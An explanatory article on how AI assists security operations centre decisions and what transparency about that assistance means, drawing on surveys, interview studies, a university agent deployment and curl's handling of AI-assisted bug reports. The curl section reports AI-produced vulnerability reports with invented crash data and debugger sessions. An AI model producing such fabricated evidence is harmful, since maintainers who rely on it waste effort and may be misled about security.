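# Transparency about AI assistance in security decisions

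## What does it mean for AI to assist a security decision?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks and decides how to respond. Large companies, public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure either run their own or hire one from an outside firm. Most of its decisions are small, such as closing a warning, passing one to a colleague, disabling an account or cutting a laptop off from the network. AI now supplies scores, rankings, summaries, gathered evidence, verdicts and recommended actions for such decisions, and any of these counts as AI assistance once it reaches the decision. Transparency about that assistance means being able to show what the AI contributed to a particular decision. Both the analyst who has to act and whoever has to answer for the action later may want to know this.

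### From alert to closure

*The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) divides the work of every security operations center (SOC) into the same five stages: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter, and responding to real threats. Collection and detection are mostly automated. Laptops, servers, firewalls and sign-in systems send their records to a central store, usually a security information and event management (SIEM) system, and rules or statistical models raise an alert when a record matches a suspicious pattern.

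People become involved at alert triage, where they decide whether an automated warning reflects a real attack and whether to escalate or close it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts do the first triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and look for intruders that no alert has detected. Job titles vary between centres, and the three tiers work alongside engineers, managers and staff who test the defences by attacking them.

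A Tier 1 analyst with a new alert spends most of the time collecting context, such as which machine was involved, who it belongs to, whether the outside address has a bad reputation, and whether the same thing happened last week and turned out to be a software update. The analyst then either closes the alert with a short written report or escalates it. An escalated alert may end in a response, such as blocking an address or disabling an account. Closing an alert is also a security decision, because closing one wrongly leaves an attacker inside.

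The volume of alerts explains much of the demand for AI. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half of them are never investigated. Almost all alerts are false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

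When real threats are rare, even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million alerts are real. A classifier that catches 99% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 99 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one flag in a hundred is genuine. Statisticians call ignoring this effect the base-rate fallacy. Because of the effect, an analyst can infer very little from a tool's high accuracy figure about how far to trust a particular alert.

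### Classifiers, assistants and agents

Three kinds of AI assist with this work, and they contribute different things.

A classifier takes a fixed list of facts about an event, such as the hour, the source address and the number of failed attempts, and outputs a score or a label. SOCs used classifiers long before language models existed. Some rank the queue so that analysts see the most likely attacks first, and some group related alerts into one incident. Others filter alerts. Ndichu and colleagues formally describe a filter as a function that maps an alert's features to one of two outcomes, pass or suppress. An analyst with time to spare can still review an alert at the bottom of a ranked queue, but no human makes a decision about a suppressed one.

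A language-model assistant responds with text to a typed request. An analyst might paste in an obscure command from a log and ask what it does, or paste in a rough incident note and ask for a cleaner one. The analyst has already found the evidence, and the assistant interprets it.

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with access to tools. The model writes a query, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the model writes up the case. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an agent inside the SOC of a large university. Given a ticket (the file that a SOC keeps on an alert), the agent looks up the suspicious outside address with reputation services, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, and traces that machine through its hardware address to a registered owner. It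 then drafts a report with an assessment and a recommended action. Each query depends on the last result, so the agent also selects much of the evidence that the analyst will read.

Commercial products can combine all three, which makes "we use AI" a fairly empty statement about any given SOC.

### How SOCs use AI in 2026

The best-known adoption figures don't separate older machine learning from the newest agents. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) analysed 444 responses to the yearly survey of the SANS Institute, a security training company. It found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% without one. The most common approach, at 38%, is to use a vendor's product without customising it. Because the headline question covers all kinds of machine learning, the 79% figure doesn't show how many SOCs let a language model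 draft verdicts. The survey also has commercial sponsors, some of whom sell to SOCs, though the gap between use and defined use doesn't favour them.

Satisfaction is lower than adoption. In the SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report, a separate survey of roughly 200 SOCs, about 10% of respondents said AI provided excellent value, 19% said good value, and the remaining 71% said some value or none (reported in The Hacker News, 2026).

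For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. Many of their worries had shifted from false alarms to missed attacks, which they expected to result from over-reliance, where people accept wrong AI output they should have questioned. Vendors increasingly market autonomous AI for SOCs, but Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* that researchers know little about what practitioners do with such tools.

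Two studies looked at actual use instead of asking about it. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts typed into GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a firm that monitors other companies' systems around the clock. Three researchers sorted every query by the task behind it:

| Task | Share of queries |
|---|---|
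| Understanding, analysing or writing commands | 31% |
| Writing and editing text | 22% |
| Code, scripts and search patterns | 11% |

The remainder was spread across smaller tasks. In about 4% of queries across all tasks, analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, the share was 3%, and these came from only seven analysts. Exchanges were short, and three quarters of the 532 conversations with more than one query had only two or three.

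Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and context from a language model but prefer to make the decision themselves. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, describes the result the same way and plans a follow-up on two years of data. The conclusion may well be right, but these data are weaker evidence for it than they appear. GPT-4 was not connected to the SOC's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential material. An analyst who wanted to know whether an alert was real had little reason to ask a model that had no access to the logs. Participation was also voluntary and very uneven (one participant typed around 600 of the queries), and nobody measured whether the answers led to better decisions.

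The 4% figure measures how often analysts asked GPT-4 for a judgement, and they must have received one more often than that. The researchers found that GPT-4's replies to questions about commands often inferred the intent behind a command and highlighted suspicious behaviour, so an analyst who only asked what a command does could still get something close to a verdict.

By 2026 the tools had changed, and the agent that Banstola and colleagues built offers a verdict on every ticket, whether or not analysts ask for one. They compared its drafts with what six experienced analysts filed on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. The analysts kept at least part of the text on 91% of tickets, filed the same verdict on 67% and kept the recommended action on 69%. So the analysts kept the evidence the agent gathered much more often than its judgement.

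The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved traffic to a tunnelling service, which looks odd in isolation but is ordinary on a network full of students running their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the agent could not have learned it from any of its tools.

The rates come from one university, and from tickets the analysts chose to give to the agent. The analysts could also see the draft when they decided. When their verdict matched the draft, they may have reached it alone or been persuaded by the draft, and the 67% includes an unknown mix of both cases.

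### The travelling employee

In a hypothetical case, a company's SOC receives an alert about an employee's account. After several failed attempts to log in through the VPN (virtual private network, the encrypted connection that staff use from outside the office), a login succeeds from an outside address the account has never used. Soon afterwards, a large data transfer begins. The AI estimates a 90% chance that an attacker controls the account and recommends disabling it. An analyst does so. The employee turns out to have been travelling, and the logins and the transfer were legitimate.

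If the tool's scores are well calibrated, about ten of every hundred alerts scored at 90% will have an innocent explanation, such as someone staying in a hotel. A single bad outcome therefore can't show whether the score was poor or whether the analyst was unwise to act on it.

What people usually ask next is "what was the AI's role?", and that runs three questions together.

To explain an AI's output is to give the reasons the AI produced it. For example, an unfamiliar address might have raised an alert's score the most, followed by the size of the transfer. This explanation concerns the model and its inputs, so it would be the same even if no analyst had read the alert.

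The AI's influence on the decision is the difference between what the analyst did and what the same analyst would have done without the AI. Perhaps the analyst would have disabled the account because of the transfer alone. Or perhaps the analyst would have called the employee first, but the 90% probability made the call seem unnecessary. The AI's list of events, its probability and its recommendation could each have affected the decision. The study of the university SOC gives a reason to treat them separately, since analysts there often used the evidence but disregarded the advice.

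An AI can influence a security decision without recommending one. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that suggests which categories of network data to inspect and shows evidence for and against each type of event, without recommending any of them. Thirteen volunteers, none of them SOC analysts, classified events 21.1% more accurately with its help. The trial was small and the participants were beginners, but it shows that guiding what a person looks at can change their decision.

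What anyone can show about a decision afterwards depends on the decision record, meaning the stored inputs, AI outputs, human actions and times from which somebody could reconstruct the decision. If the record shows that the score arrived at 22:14 and the analyst disabled the account at 22:15, it establishes the order of events. It does not show whether the analyst was following the recommendation or had already decided to disable the account after seeing the transfer.

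The company might be able to answer one of these questions well but not the others. For example, it might be able to explain the 90% score in full but have no idea whether it mattered, or be quite sure that it mattered, because the analyst admits it, but be unable to say where the score came from.

### Approval before, supervision after

The invented case is an example of human approval, in which the AI proposes an action and nothing happens to the account until an analyst acts. The university's agent worked under a strict version of this. Banstola and colleagues gave it read-only tools, so it could look things up but could not close a ticket or disable an account, and the only result of a run that went wrong was a wasted investigation.

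The alternative to approving an action beforehand is supervising it afterwards. Software disables an account as soon as its score passes a threshold, and an analyst later reviews the case and restores access if the alarm was false. Suppose a well-calibrated score gives each of a hundred accounts a 90% chance of being compromised. Supervision would lock out about ten innocent employees until an analyst reviews their cases, while requiring approval would leave about ninety intruders with access during the wait. Which is worse depends on how long the queue is and what the SOC can undo. An analyst can re-enable an account in minutes but cannot retrieve data that an attacker has copied.

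The choice between approval and supervision also changes what influence means. When an analyst approves the AI's recommendation, the question is whether they would have disabled the account without it. Under supervision, the AI's output has already taken effect, so the remaining question is whether the reviewer's check changed anything.

Approval can become a formality if analysts accept every recommendation within seconds, and an organisation chart won't show whether this is happening. How often analysts reject recommendations is a better guide. At the university, analysts struck out the recommended action on 34 of the 108 tickets, in two cases because someone had already taken it.

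## Who wants to see the AI's part in a decision, and why?

The analyst who approves a recommendation has an interest in what the AI contributed, and so do the colleague who may take over the case, the engineer who tunes the system, and the security chief who is accountable for it. Outside the SOC, the person whose account the analyst disabled also has an interest, as may a customer who pays for the service. These people make different decisions, so information that helps one can be useless to another.

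### What 25 practitioners said

The fullest account of what people inside SOCs want comes from interviews by Thurner and colleagues. They deliberately recruited across the whole hierarchy, because analysts, engineers and managers are all involved in adopting a language model. The 25 participants were seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers (who test the defences by attacking them) and six managers, including four chief information security officers (CISOs). All of them had used language models before.

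The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants listed possible uses of language models on an online whiteboard, placed them on a grid of impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow for one of them, and then had to argue against their own design. The interviewer waited until after that to present five risks for them to rate: hallucination (fabricated output), bias, model drift (performance that worsens over time), over-reliance and data leakage. The researchers also noted whether each claim came from experience or imagination.

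Participants came up with 15 uses for AI. They were happy to let it write reports and summaries, draft scripts, and make sense of logs from unfamiliar devices. One engineer's SOC was testing AI-written report text at the time of the interview and later put it into production. About half imagined a language model spotting anomalies in logs, but they doubted it was feasible, partly because there was so much data and partly because they thought alarms should follow fixed rules. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one red teamer said. A majority wanted help with triage but preferred not to automate the decision.

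Security professionals disagreed about letting AI respond to an attack. One analyst thought automated action was too risky, while another thought delay was worse, since an administrator can unlock an account the next day. The CISO of a company with more than 150,000 employees already used a language model to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins.

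Worry shifted from false alarms to missed attacks because an analyst can see and discard a false alarm, but nobody looks again if a model wrongly calls an alert harmless and the analyst trusts it. A majority of participants therefore wanted models to err towards false alarms. This creates a problem they did not resolve, because more false alarms mean more work, and participants listed time pressure and exhaustion among the reasons people accept AI output unchecked.

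Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost every interview, and most participants blamed people for it more than technology. Besides workload, they mentioned inexperience, habit, fluent explanations, and a weaker sense of responsibility when an AI shares the decision. One SOC manager said an analyst would skip a review because the tool works well, then skip it again, and eventually the model would be making decisions without anyone having noticed the change. A few participants admitted they don't always verify the output.

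Many also complained that they could no longer trace a result, and they wanted reasoning and sources so that they could check an assessment. One analyst said the field used to be able to explain how it got from A to B, but now simply arrives at B. Others were less confident that reasoning and sources would help, since citations can be unreliable and a language model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer. Almost everyone suggested retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers, but only one reported using it.

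These opinions come from volunteers interested in language models, most of them in Western Europe. The researchers themselves put over-reliance on the list of risks, which may have made it more prominent, and nobody measured how often analysts accepted a wrong output. The admissions of skipped checks deserve somewhat more weight, because people had a reason to hide them.

### Inside the SOC

The analyst has to decide within minutes, so the most useful information is quick to check and could change the decision. With the travelling employee, that might be the log entry behind the unfamiliar address, or the fact that the tool didn't check the employee's travel bookings. An output is verifiable if a person can check it against its source without redoing the work. For example, the analyst can verify the claim that a login came from a certain address at 22:06, but not a 90% score on its own.

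A colleague who takes over the case must decide whether to build on the existing work or start again. Suppose the colleague reads in the ticket that the outside address has a clean reputation. The colleague can move on if the first analyst looked it up, but if an agent wrote that sentence and the analyst left it in unread, no person has checked it. The ticket looks the same either way. This must come up often at the university SOC, where analysts usually kept some of the agent's text. The colleague needs to know who did which step, but may not care how the model works.

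Engineers want to know what to repair, so they rarely care about a single alert. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. An engineer who saw only the verdicts might replace the model, but the inputs would show that nobody had given it the backup schedule, and a replacement without the schedule could make the same mistake. About half the participants blamed missing context for unreliable output, though the researchers point out that they may be partly wrong, since they are experts in security and not in language models. An engineer can only find out whether missing context is to blame by comparing the inputs and outputs of many cases.

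The security chief decides how much to delegate to the AI and has to answer for the result. When deciding how much to delegate, the chief learns more from patterns than from single cases. For example, a falling rate of rejected recommendations could be an early sign of the drift that the SOC manager described, although it could also mean that the tool has improved. After a breach, the chief needs to reconstruct one decision. One CISO in the interviews asked who is responsible when a language model makes a mistake, and listed the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO and the vendor. Knowing what the AI contributed helps to establish what each of them did or failed to do, but who should bear the blame depends on what the organisation and its vendor agreed beforehand.

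### Customers and suspects

A company that outsources its SOC decides whether to keep the provider and, after an incident, whether to believe the provider's account. Sophos, a security vendor, says that autonomous functions review and close more than 50% of the cases in its managed service, which has over 60,000 customers. Its regional security chief, Aaron Bugal, told PCQuest that customers should be able to see how AI improves the quality of investigations, and advised reviewing autonomous decisions especially closely in the first 90 to 180 days. All of this comes from the vendor. The share of closed cases doesn't show how many closures were wrong or whether a person looked at the alert that preceded a customer's breach, and a customer would want to know both. The CISO who asked about responsibility expected a customer hit by ransomware to have no patience with "fancy tech" and to demand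 accountability.

The person locked out has to decide whether to contest the action and what evidence to offer. They can't rebut a vague report of "suspicious activity", but if they are told that the SOC objected to a login from a Lisbon address on Tuesday evening, they can produce a hotel bill showing they were there. The bill is equally good evidence whether an AI or an analyst picked out the login, so for this purpose the facts matter more than the AI's part in finding them.

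Knowing the AI's part in a decision matters more when the error may be systematic. Interview participants had seen language models flag emails as phishing because of broken English or foreign-language patterns. An employee who writes in a second language has reason to ask how the software treats everyone who writes that way, which an explanation of one blocked email cannot show.

Whatever legal right a suspect has to an explanation, a SOC has good reason to be careful about giving one. If the alert was correct, the person asking may be the intruder, and a detailed answer would show them what to avoid next time. The SOC can reduce this risk by first confirming the employee's identity through another channel. Thurner and colleagues interviewed only people who work in SOCs, so what suspects want is largely a guess here. An employee locked out by mistake might disagree with the analyst who thought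 such a lockout was no big deal.

### AI-assisted reports to curl

Software maintainers outside the SOC face a similar decision when they receive vulnerability reports, and one project, curl, has documented its experience publicly for years. curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Anyone can send the project a report claiming a security flaw. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that a team of seven experienced maintainers assessed each claim, questioned the reporter and tested any code included with it. This took from hours to several days.

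In autumn 2023 a user wrongly warned the project that details of an unpublished vulnerability had leaked. *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (Stenberg, 2024) describes how the report mixed facts from old security issues into something new and false. The user had volunteered that they used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and this disclosure made the report easier to judge.

By May 2025 so many such reports were arriving that Stenberg made disclosure compulsory. Everyone who reported a security problem had to state whether they had used AI to find it or to write the report (rule quoted in Willison, 2025). Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to test their understanding, and curl would instantly ban anyone who sent "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-made reports. The project had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help. Curl was more relaxed about contributed code,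 which it judged by quality, whatever tool the contributor had used (Open Source Security, 2025).

The quality of reports to curl kept falling. In earlier years more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 the share dropped below 5%, Stenberg writes in *Tag Archives*, a collection of his posts. Even reports that were not obviously slop got worse, and he presumed that AI had misled those senders too and that they hid it better. In January 2026 curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, none of which described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. On 31 January curl ended its bug bounty, which paid for valid reports. Since 2019 the scheme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000 in rewards.

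Some of the worst reports contained invented evidence. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examines one that included a crash, a debugger session and a printout of the processor's registers. All of it was made up, including the function that supposedly contained the flaw.

Then the reports suddenly improved. By April 2026 the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15–16%, and another 30% of reports described ordinary bugs, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. Stenberg heard of the same trend from more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. He credits better tools. Ending the payments may also have helped by removing a reason to send in guesses, but that would not explain the improvement at so many other projects.

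Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the slop had practically gone by October, and that every one of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent. The maintainers now had more decent reports than they could handle. From 26 October they made all but the most serious ones public so that outsiders could help, as Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

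### Disclosure or proof?

In 2025, a reporter's use of AI was a useful warning sign for curl's maintainers, because no AI-assisted report had yet been any good. By late 2026, every reporter would have to say they had used AI, so the answer could not help anyone decide which report to read first. Disclosure was never dependable either, since it relied on honesty from people who expected a ban. curl also managed without this information in August 2025, when it accepted its first accurate AI-found report, from Google's Big Sleep team. Stenberg notes in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) that the project didn't know how much of the work the AI had done.

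A reproducer, which is code or a set of steps that triggers the bug, is more useful because maintainers can run it themselves without trusting the sender or the sender's software. The invented debugger session looked like proof, but running the steps would have exposed it. Producing a good reproducer used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a flaw, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two.

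But a reproducer only shows that the bug exists. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security flaws, sent curl 45 findings that it classed as vulnerabilities, with reproducers attached. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
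| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong finding described the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The count was low partly because the project had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities. Even so, the scanner was much better at finding bugs than at judging whether they mattered for security. Reproducing a bug doesn't settle that question, which depends on how people use curl and what an attacker could realistically do.

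For that part, maintainers need a person who understands the problem and can discuss it. curl's disclosure policy now asks reporters to explain an issue briefly "in your own human voice" instead of pasting in long AI-generated explanations.

The AI's role still matters in one decision, how long to keep a flaw secret. Maintainers traditionally withhold details until a fix is ready. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network software HAProxy, argues in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that waiting is pointless if a widely available tool found the flaw, because someone else can find and publish it the next day.

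So maintainers mostly need proof, and a SOC can use the same approach up to a point. An analyst can rerun the search behind an AI's claim and confirm that a large transfer took place, much as a maintainer runs a reproducer. But whether the employee or an intruder made the transfer depends on context, as does whether a bug is a vulnerability. Analysts also have less time. curl's maintainers can spend days on a report, while a SOC with thousands of alerts a day has minutes at best for each one.

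### Is a good track record enough?

One could object that transparency is unnecessary if the AI is right often enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and few analysts could explain how their malware scanner works. On this view, a SOC should measure how often its AI errs, use it where the error rate is low, and stop asking for explanations. One engineer in the interviews made a similar argument, saying that over-reliance would not matter if the model never made errors.

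Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an opinion piece from Exaforce, which sells AI for SOCs, describes teams that begin by approving every recommendation. They let the system act alone on a category of alerts as it builds a record of accurate conclusions there. The piece claims that one customer cut its average investigation time by 95%, but this is a vendor's figure and measures speed, not accuracy. It also advises buyers to ask whether a system can show the evidence behind every conclusion, so it does not treat a track record as a substitute for evidence.

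A lot of routine work, such as blocking spam, doesn't need an explanation for each decision. When decisions are frequent and easy to reverse, and mistakes are discovered quickly, a measured error rate is probably better evidence than an explanation, which may be persuasive but wrong. Many security decisions don't meet all three conditions.

Accuracy is a poor measure when attacks are rare. In the SOC where only about 0.01% of alerts were linked to a true attack, a tool that closed every alert as harmless would be 99.99% accurate and miss every attack. It would be more sensible to measure how many real attacks the tool catches, but a SOC may never learn about the ones the tool missed. If the SOC instead measures how often the tool agrees with its analysts, and the analysts habitually accept the tool's output, the tool will look excellent.

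The record also depends on what counts as success. Of OSS-Scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem in the code, but its success rate at finding vulnerabilities, its stated task, was 11%.

An average can hide a category in which the tool is always wrong. A model that handles 99% of alerts correctly might still flag the backups every night. Measuring each category separately, as the Exaforce piece suggests, deals with this well but doesn't help with attacks that have no precedent. One engineer pointed out that the most capable attackers use tools nobody has seen before, and another worried that a model would favour common threats over rare, sophisticated ones. Unlike aspirin, a security tool faces opponents, and an attacker who learns which alerts a SOC closes automatically can try to make an attack resemble them.

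A track record seems to me least adequate when the analyst knows something the tool may not. In the earlier example of a hundred accounts scored at 90%, ninety have an intruder and ten belong to innocent employees. Suppose a booked trip matches the login for eight of the ten innocent employees but only two of the ninety compromised accounts. Then only two of the ten accounts with a matching trip have an intruder, so an analyst who finds such a booking should lower the estimate from 90% to 20%.

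Lowering the 90% because of the booking is correct only if the tool had not already considered it. If it had, the 90% stands, and an analyst who lowers it counts the trip twice. The tool's accuracy is the same in both situations, so testing the tool cannot show the analyst which one applies. A list of the data the tool used would show this, even if it didn't show how the model weighed them.

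## What explanation do security analysts find useful?

A list of the data behind a score, like the one that would settle how to treat the booked trip, is a simple explanation. Researchers mostly began with a more mathematical kind, feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the credit for a model's output, such as the unfamiliar address's share of the 90%. The two best-known methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate these shares by altering the inputs and measuring how the output changes. They mainly serve data scientists who want to understand and repair their own models. Until 2022, hardly anyone had asked security analysts whether these methods also help them work through a queue of alerts.

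### The early interviews

Eriksson and Grov were, as far as they knew, the first to do so, in *Towards XAI in the SOC* (XAI stands for explainable AI). They interviewed ten people who worked in one SOC or supported it. Each looked at two alerts about a port scan, in which somebody probes a machine to find out which services it runs. One alert came from a hand-written rule that fires when a single address sends more than 50 packets of a certain type within a second. The other came from a neural network, and participants saw it with no explanation, with one from LIME and with one from SHAP.

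Anyone who reads the rule knows why it fired. SHAP's table was harder to understand. The three most important inputs it listed were a label for a type of network traffic, a "time to live" of 254 (roughly, how many more hops a packet may travel) and a window size of zero. Although participants also received a summary of the training data and a short text on why such values might matter, they felt that the network's alert gave them too little explanation to base a decision on. They didn't expect either kind of alert to save time.

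Two results surprised Eriksson and Grov. One participant liked SHAP and LIME because they pointed to values the participant would never have thought to check. Many participants also wanted to know more about the model as a whole, which the researchers had regarded as a matter for data scientists and had intended to hide.

Participants' first requirement for a good alert was that an analyst can act on it. They also wanted to know which machines belong to the organisation, where on the network the sensor sits, what came of earlier alerts of the same type, and how often the rule or model had been right. A SHAP table contains none of this information. The study covered one kind of attack and one employer, so it is weak evidence of how common these preferences are.

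The following year, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, reported on interviews with 18 security practitioners from a wider range of organisations. The interviewers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help:

| Explanation | Example | Participants who expected it to help |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | The file contacts a server that attackers are known to use | 15 |
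| Confidence | The file is malicious with 90% confidence | 14 |
| Similar examples | The file resembles three known pieces of malware | 16 |
| Highlighted history | The file appeared in these earlier attacks | 16 |

Because approval was so uniform, it doesn't help anyone choose between the four, and it is easy to approve of an idea in an interview. The reasons people gave are more informative. Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the event itself, such as what the attacker was doing and what to look out for next time. Features, history and similar examples could serve both purposes. Nobody expected a confidence figure to help them understand an event, but one manager wanted it for a policy under which analysts would investigate by hand anything for which the tool's confidence was below 70%.

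Participants also asked for things that none of the four provides, such as which addresses to block or what colleagues had done about similar alerts. The manager who most wanted concrete instructions also called them risky, because a wrong instruction can do more damage than a vague explanation. Another manager saw little need for them because his SOC already had playbooks, which list the steps its leadership has approved for each type of event.

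Hand-written rules were not always clear, either. One manager described tracking down the colleague who had written a rule to ask what it meant. The Norwegian researchers' experiment used a simple rule, but in a SOC with thousands of rules written by many people, analysts may find some as opaque as a neural network.

Mink and colleagues said in their conference talk that seven of their 18 participants were managers and only two were security analysts. The rest were engineers, researchers, developers and a penetration tester. The participants' answers are therefore better evidence of what people who build, buy and manage these tools want than of what analysts want.

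### Indicators, context and next steps

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people with SOC experience and interviewed 24, nine from Tier 1, eleven from Tier 2 and four from Tier 3. Survey respondents saw mock-ups of dashboards with feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines. The published findings include quotes from the interviews but no percentages from the survey, so the survey's size supports them less than it might seem to.

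Interviewees preferred a short summary of the incident, the indicators of compromise (traces that point to an attack, such as a known malicious domain) and the next steps. One said that detailed explanations of the algorithm slow the work down. Interviewees rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions or fields showing the model's uncertainty while an alert was live. They did want a brief reason for the alert, in their own terms. For example, "The sender's domain appears on a blocklist" would suit them better than a feature weight of 0.18.

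Several participants wanted context from their own organisation. One manager said that a 92% score for a phishing email would mean more if he knew which logs or past incidents it was based on. Another participant complained that a popular detection product uses no information about the organisation it protects. Analysts also pointed out that tools explain each alert separately, while an attack usually sets off several, so someone has to work out whether a phishing email and a sudden change in a user's privileges are part of the same attack.

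This is consistent with the survey of alert screening by Ndichu and colleagues. Among the most persistent barriers to explainable AI in SOCs, they list poor integration with existing tools and explanations in formats that don't correspond to security concepts. They think language models could help by translating feature attributions into an analyst's vocabulary. However fluent, a translation can only be as good as the attribution it is based on. In one system they describe, software adds network protocol details and other context to the model's prompt. Analysts judged the resulting explanations more accurate and easier to act on than those the model produced without this context.

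Rastogi and colleagues argue that explanations should depend on the analyst's tier, using an example that closely resembles the travelling-employee case. In these logs, two VPN logins fail, a third succeeds half a minute later from the same outside address, and transfers of 10 and then 50 megabytes follow. A Tier 1 analyst needs a few clear indicators to decide whether to escalate. A Tier 2 analyst, who must find out whether other machines are affected, needs a timeline and links to other alerts. A Tier 3 analyst, who may refine the detection rules, can use details of the model.

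The division is plausible, but the study supports it less strongly than it seems to. The researchers proposed it based on earlier literature before presenting their interviews, and only four interviewees were in Tier 3. Seniority may matter as much as tier. Participants with more than three years' experience found step-by-step guidance less relevant to themselves but thought it could help newcomers.

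The paper's best-known idea is a curve on which trust rises as an explanation becomes more detailed, peaks, and then falls when there is too much to take in. The researchers derived it from interview transcripts, which they split into statements, labelled for trust and for the complexity of the explanation, and averaged. They did not test it by showing analysts explanations of different lengths. For example, one analyst remarked that they would trust a system that summarised the threat quickly. The researchers coded this as high trust at moderate complexity and low trust at extreme detail, although the analyst had not mentioned extreme detail. The curve is therefore still a hypothesis, though it may well have the right shape, since anyone can be given too much to read.

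The example explanations in the interviews were also synthetic. The researchers had a GPT model write them from realistic alerts, such as one about a phishing link, and asked participants how clear, useful and credible they were. The explanations were not based on a detection system's verdict, so participants could judge how they read but had no way to check whether they were true.

That limitation matters because the researchers report that participants were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and offered evidence. One participant reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save effort 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience to recognise the rest. This is optimistic, because an analyst who closes a real attack as a false alarm may never find out.

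### A companion for the night's tickets

Interviews show what explanations analysts expect to want, but learning what they use requires putting explanations into real tickets and observing what analysts do with them. Banstola and colleagues did this in a field study of about fourteen months, using the agent they built at the university.

Two doctoral students joined the SOC as Tier 1 analysts, trained on its procedures and worked regular shifts. They noticed that analysts spent most of a shift copying values by hand from one system to another, and comparatively little judging whether an alert was real, so they designed the agent to do the copying. The agent had read-only tools, and it ran on a computer inside the SOC so that internal addresses and people's names never left the network.

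At first the two students used it on their own tickets. For the last four months they also offered it to colleagues the managers considered experienced. In this SOC, staffed largely by students, that meant at least six months in the job. Use was voluntary. Six analysts took part, but three of them accounted for 100 of the 108 tickets.

An analyst starts by entering a ticket number. The interface streams the investigation, showing each step of the model's reasoning, each tool call and its raw response, and keeps this record afterwards. The analyst can trace a claim in the finished report back to the query that produced it. The report follows the SOC's usual format, with an assessment, a recommendation and an evidence section. If something looks wrong, the analyst can ask a question, supply a missing fact, rerun the investigation or edit the model's standing instructions. The model drafts the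 report, but the analyst files the final version and is responsible for it.

One analyst had told the researchers that more trust would require seeing "the pathway" to a conclusion, which the stream shows. Banstola and colleagues don't report how often anyone read it, but they do report that analysts seldom discussed a case with the agent. On 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst sent nothing after the opening request. In the remaining conversations, analysts asked for raw evidence, such as logs or the full contents of a packet, on six tickets and asked the agent to explain its method or sources on one. These counts are small but consistent with the interviews, where analysts cared more about evidence than about how the AI worked.

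An explanation also has to take less time than the investigation it replaces. The three main users estimated that the agent saved them between about 30% and half of their time. The records support two of these estimates. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with their own estimate of 15 minutes by hand, and another took 9.9 minutes, compared with an estimate of 10 to 20. The third took 20.6 minutes, which is longer than the 8 minutes they had estimated for a routine ticket and about the same as their estimate for a complex one. Nobody timed the manual work, and the recorded times include interruptions, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

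### Why analysts trusted a screenshot

The agent's first version reported its lookups in words. A draft might correctly state that a reputation service had no negative reports about an outside address, but analysts would not accept the statement. One insisted on repeating every lookup by hand, which left little reason to use the agent. In the first four weeks, analysts brought the agent only three tickets.

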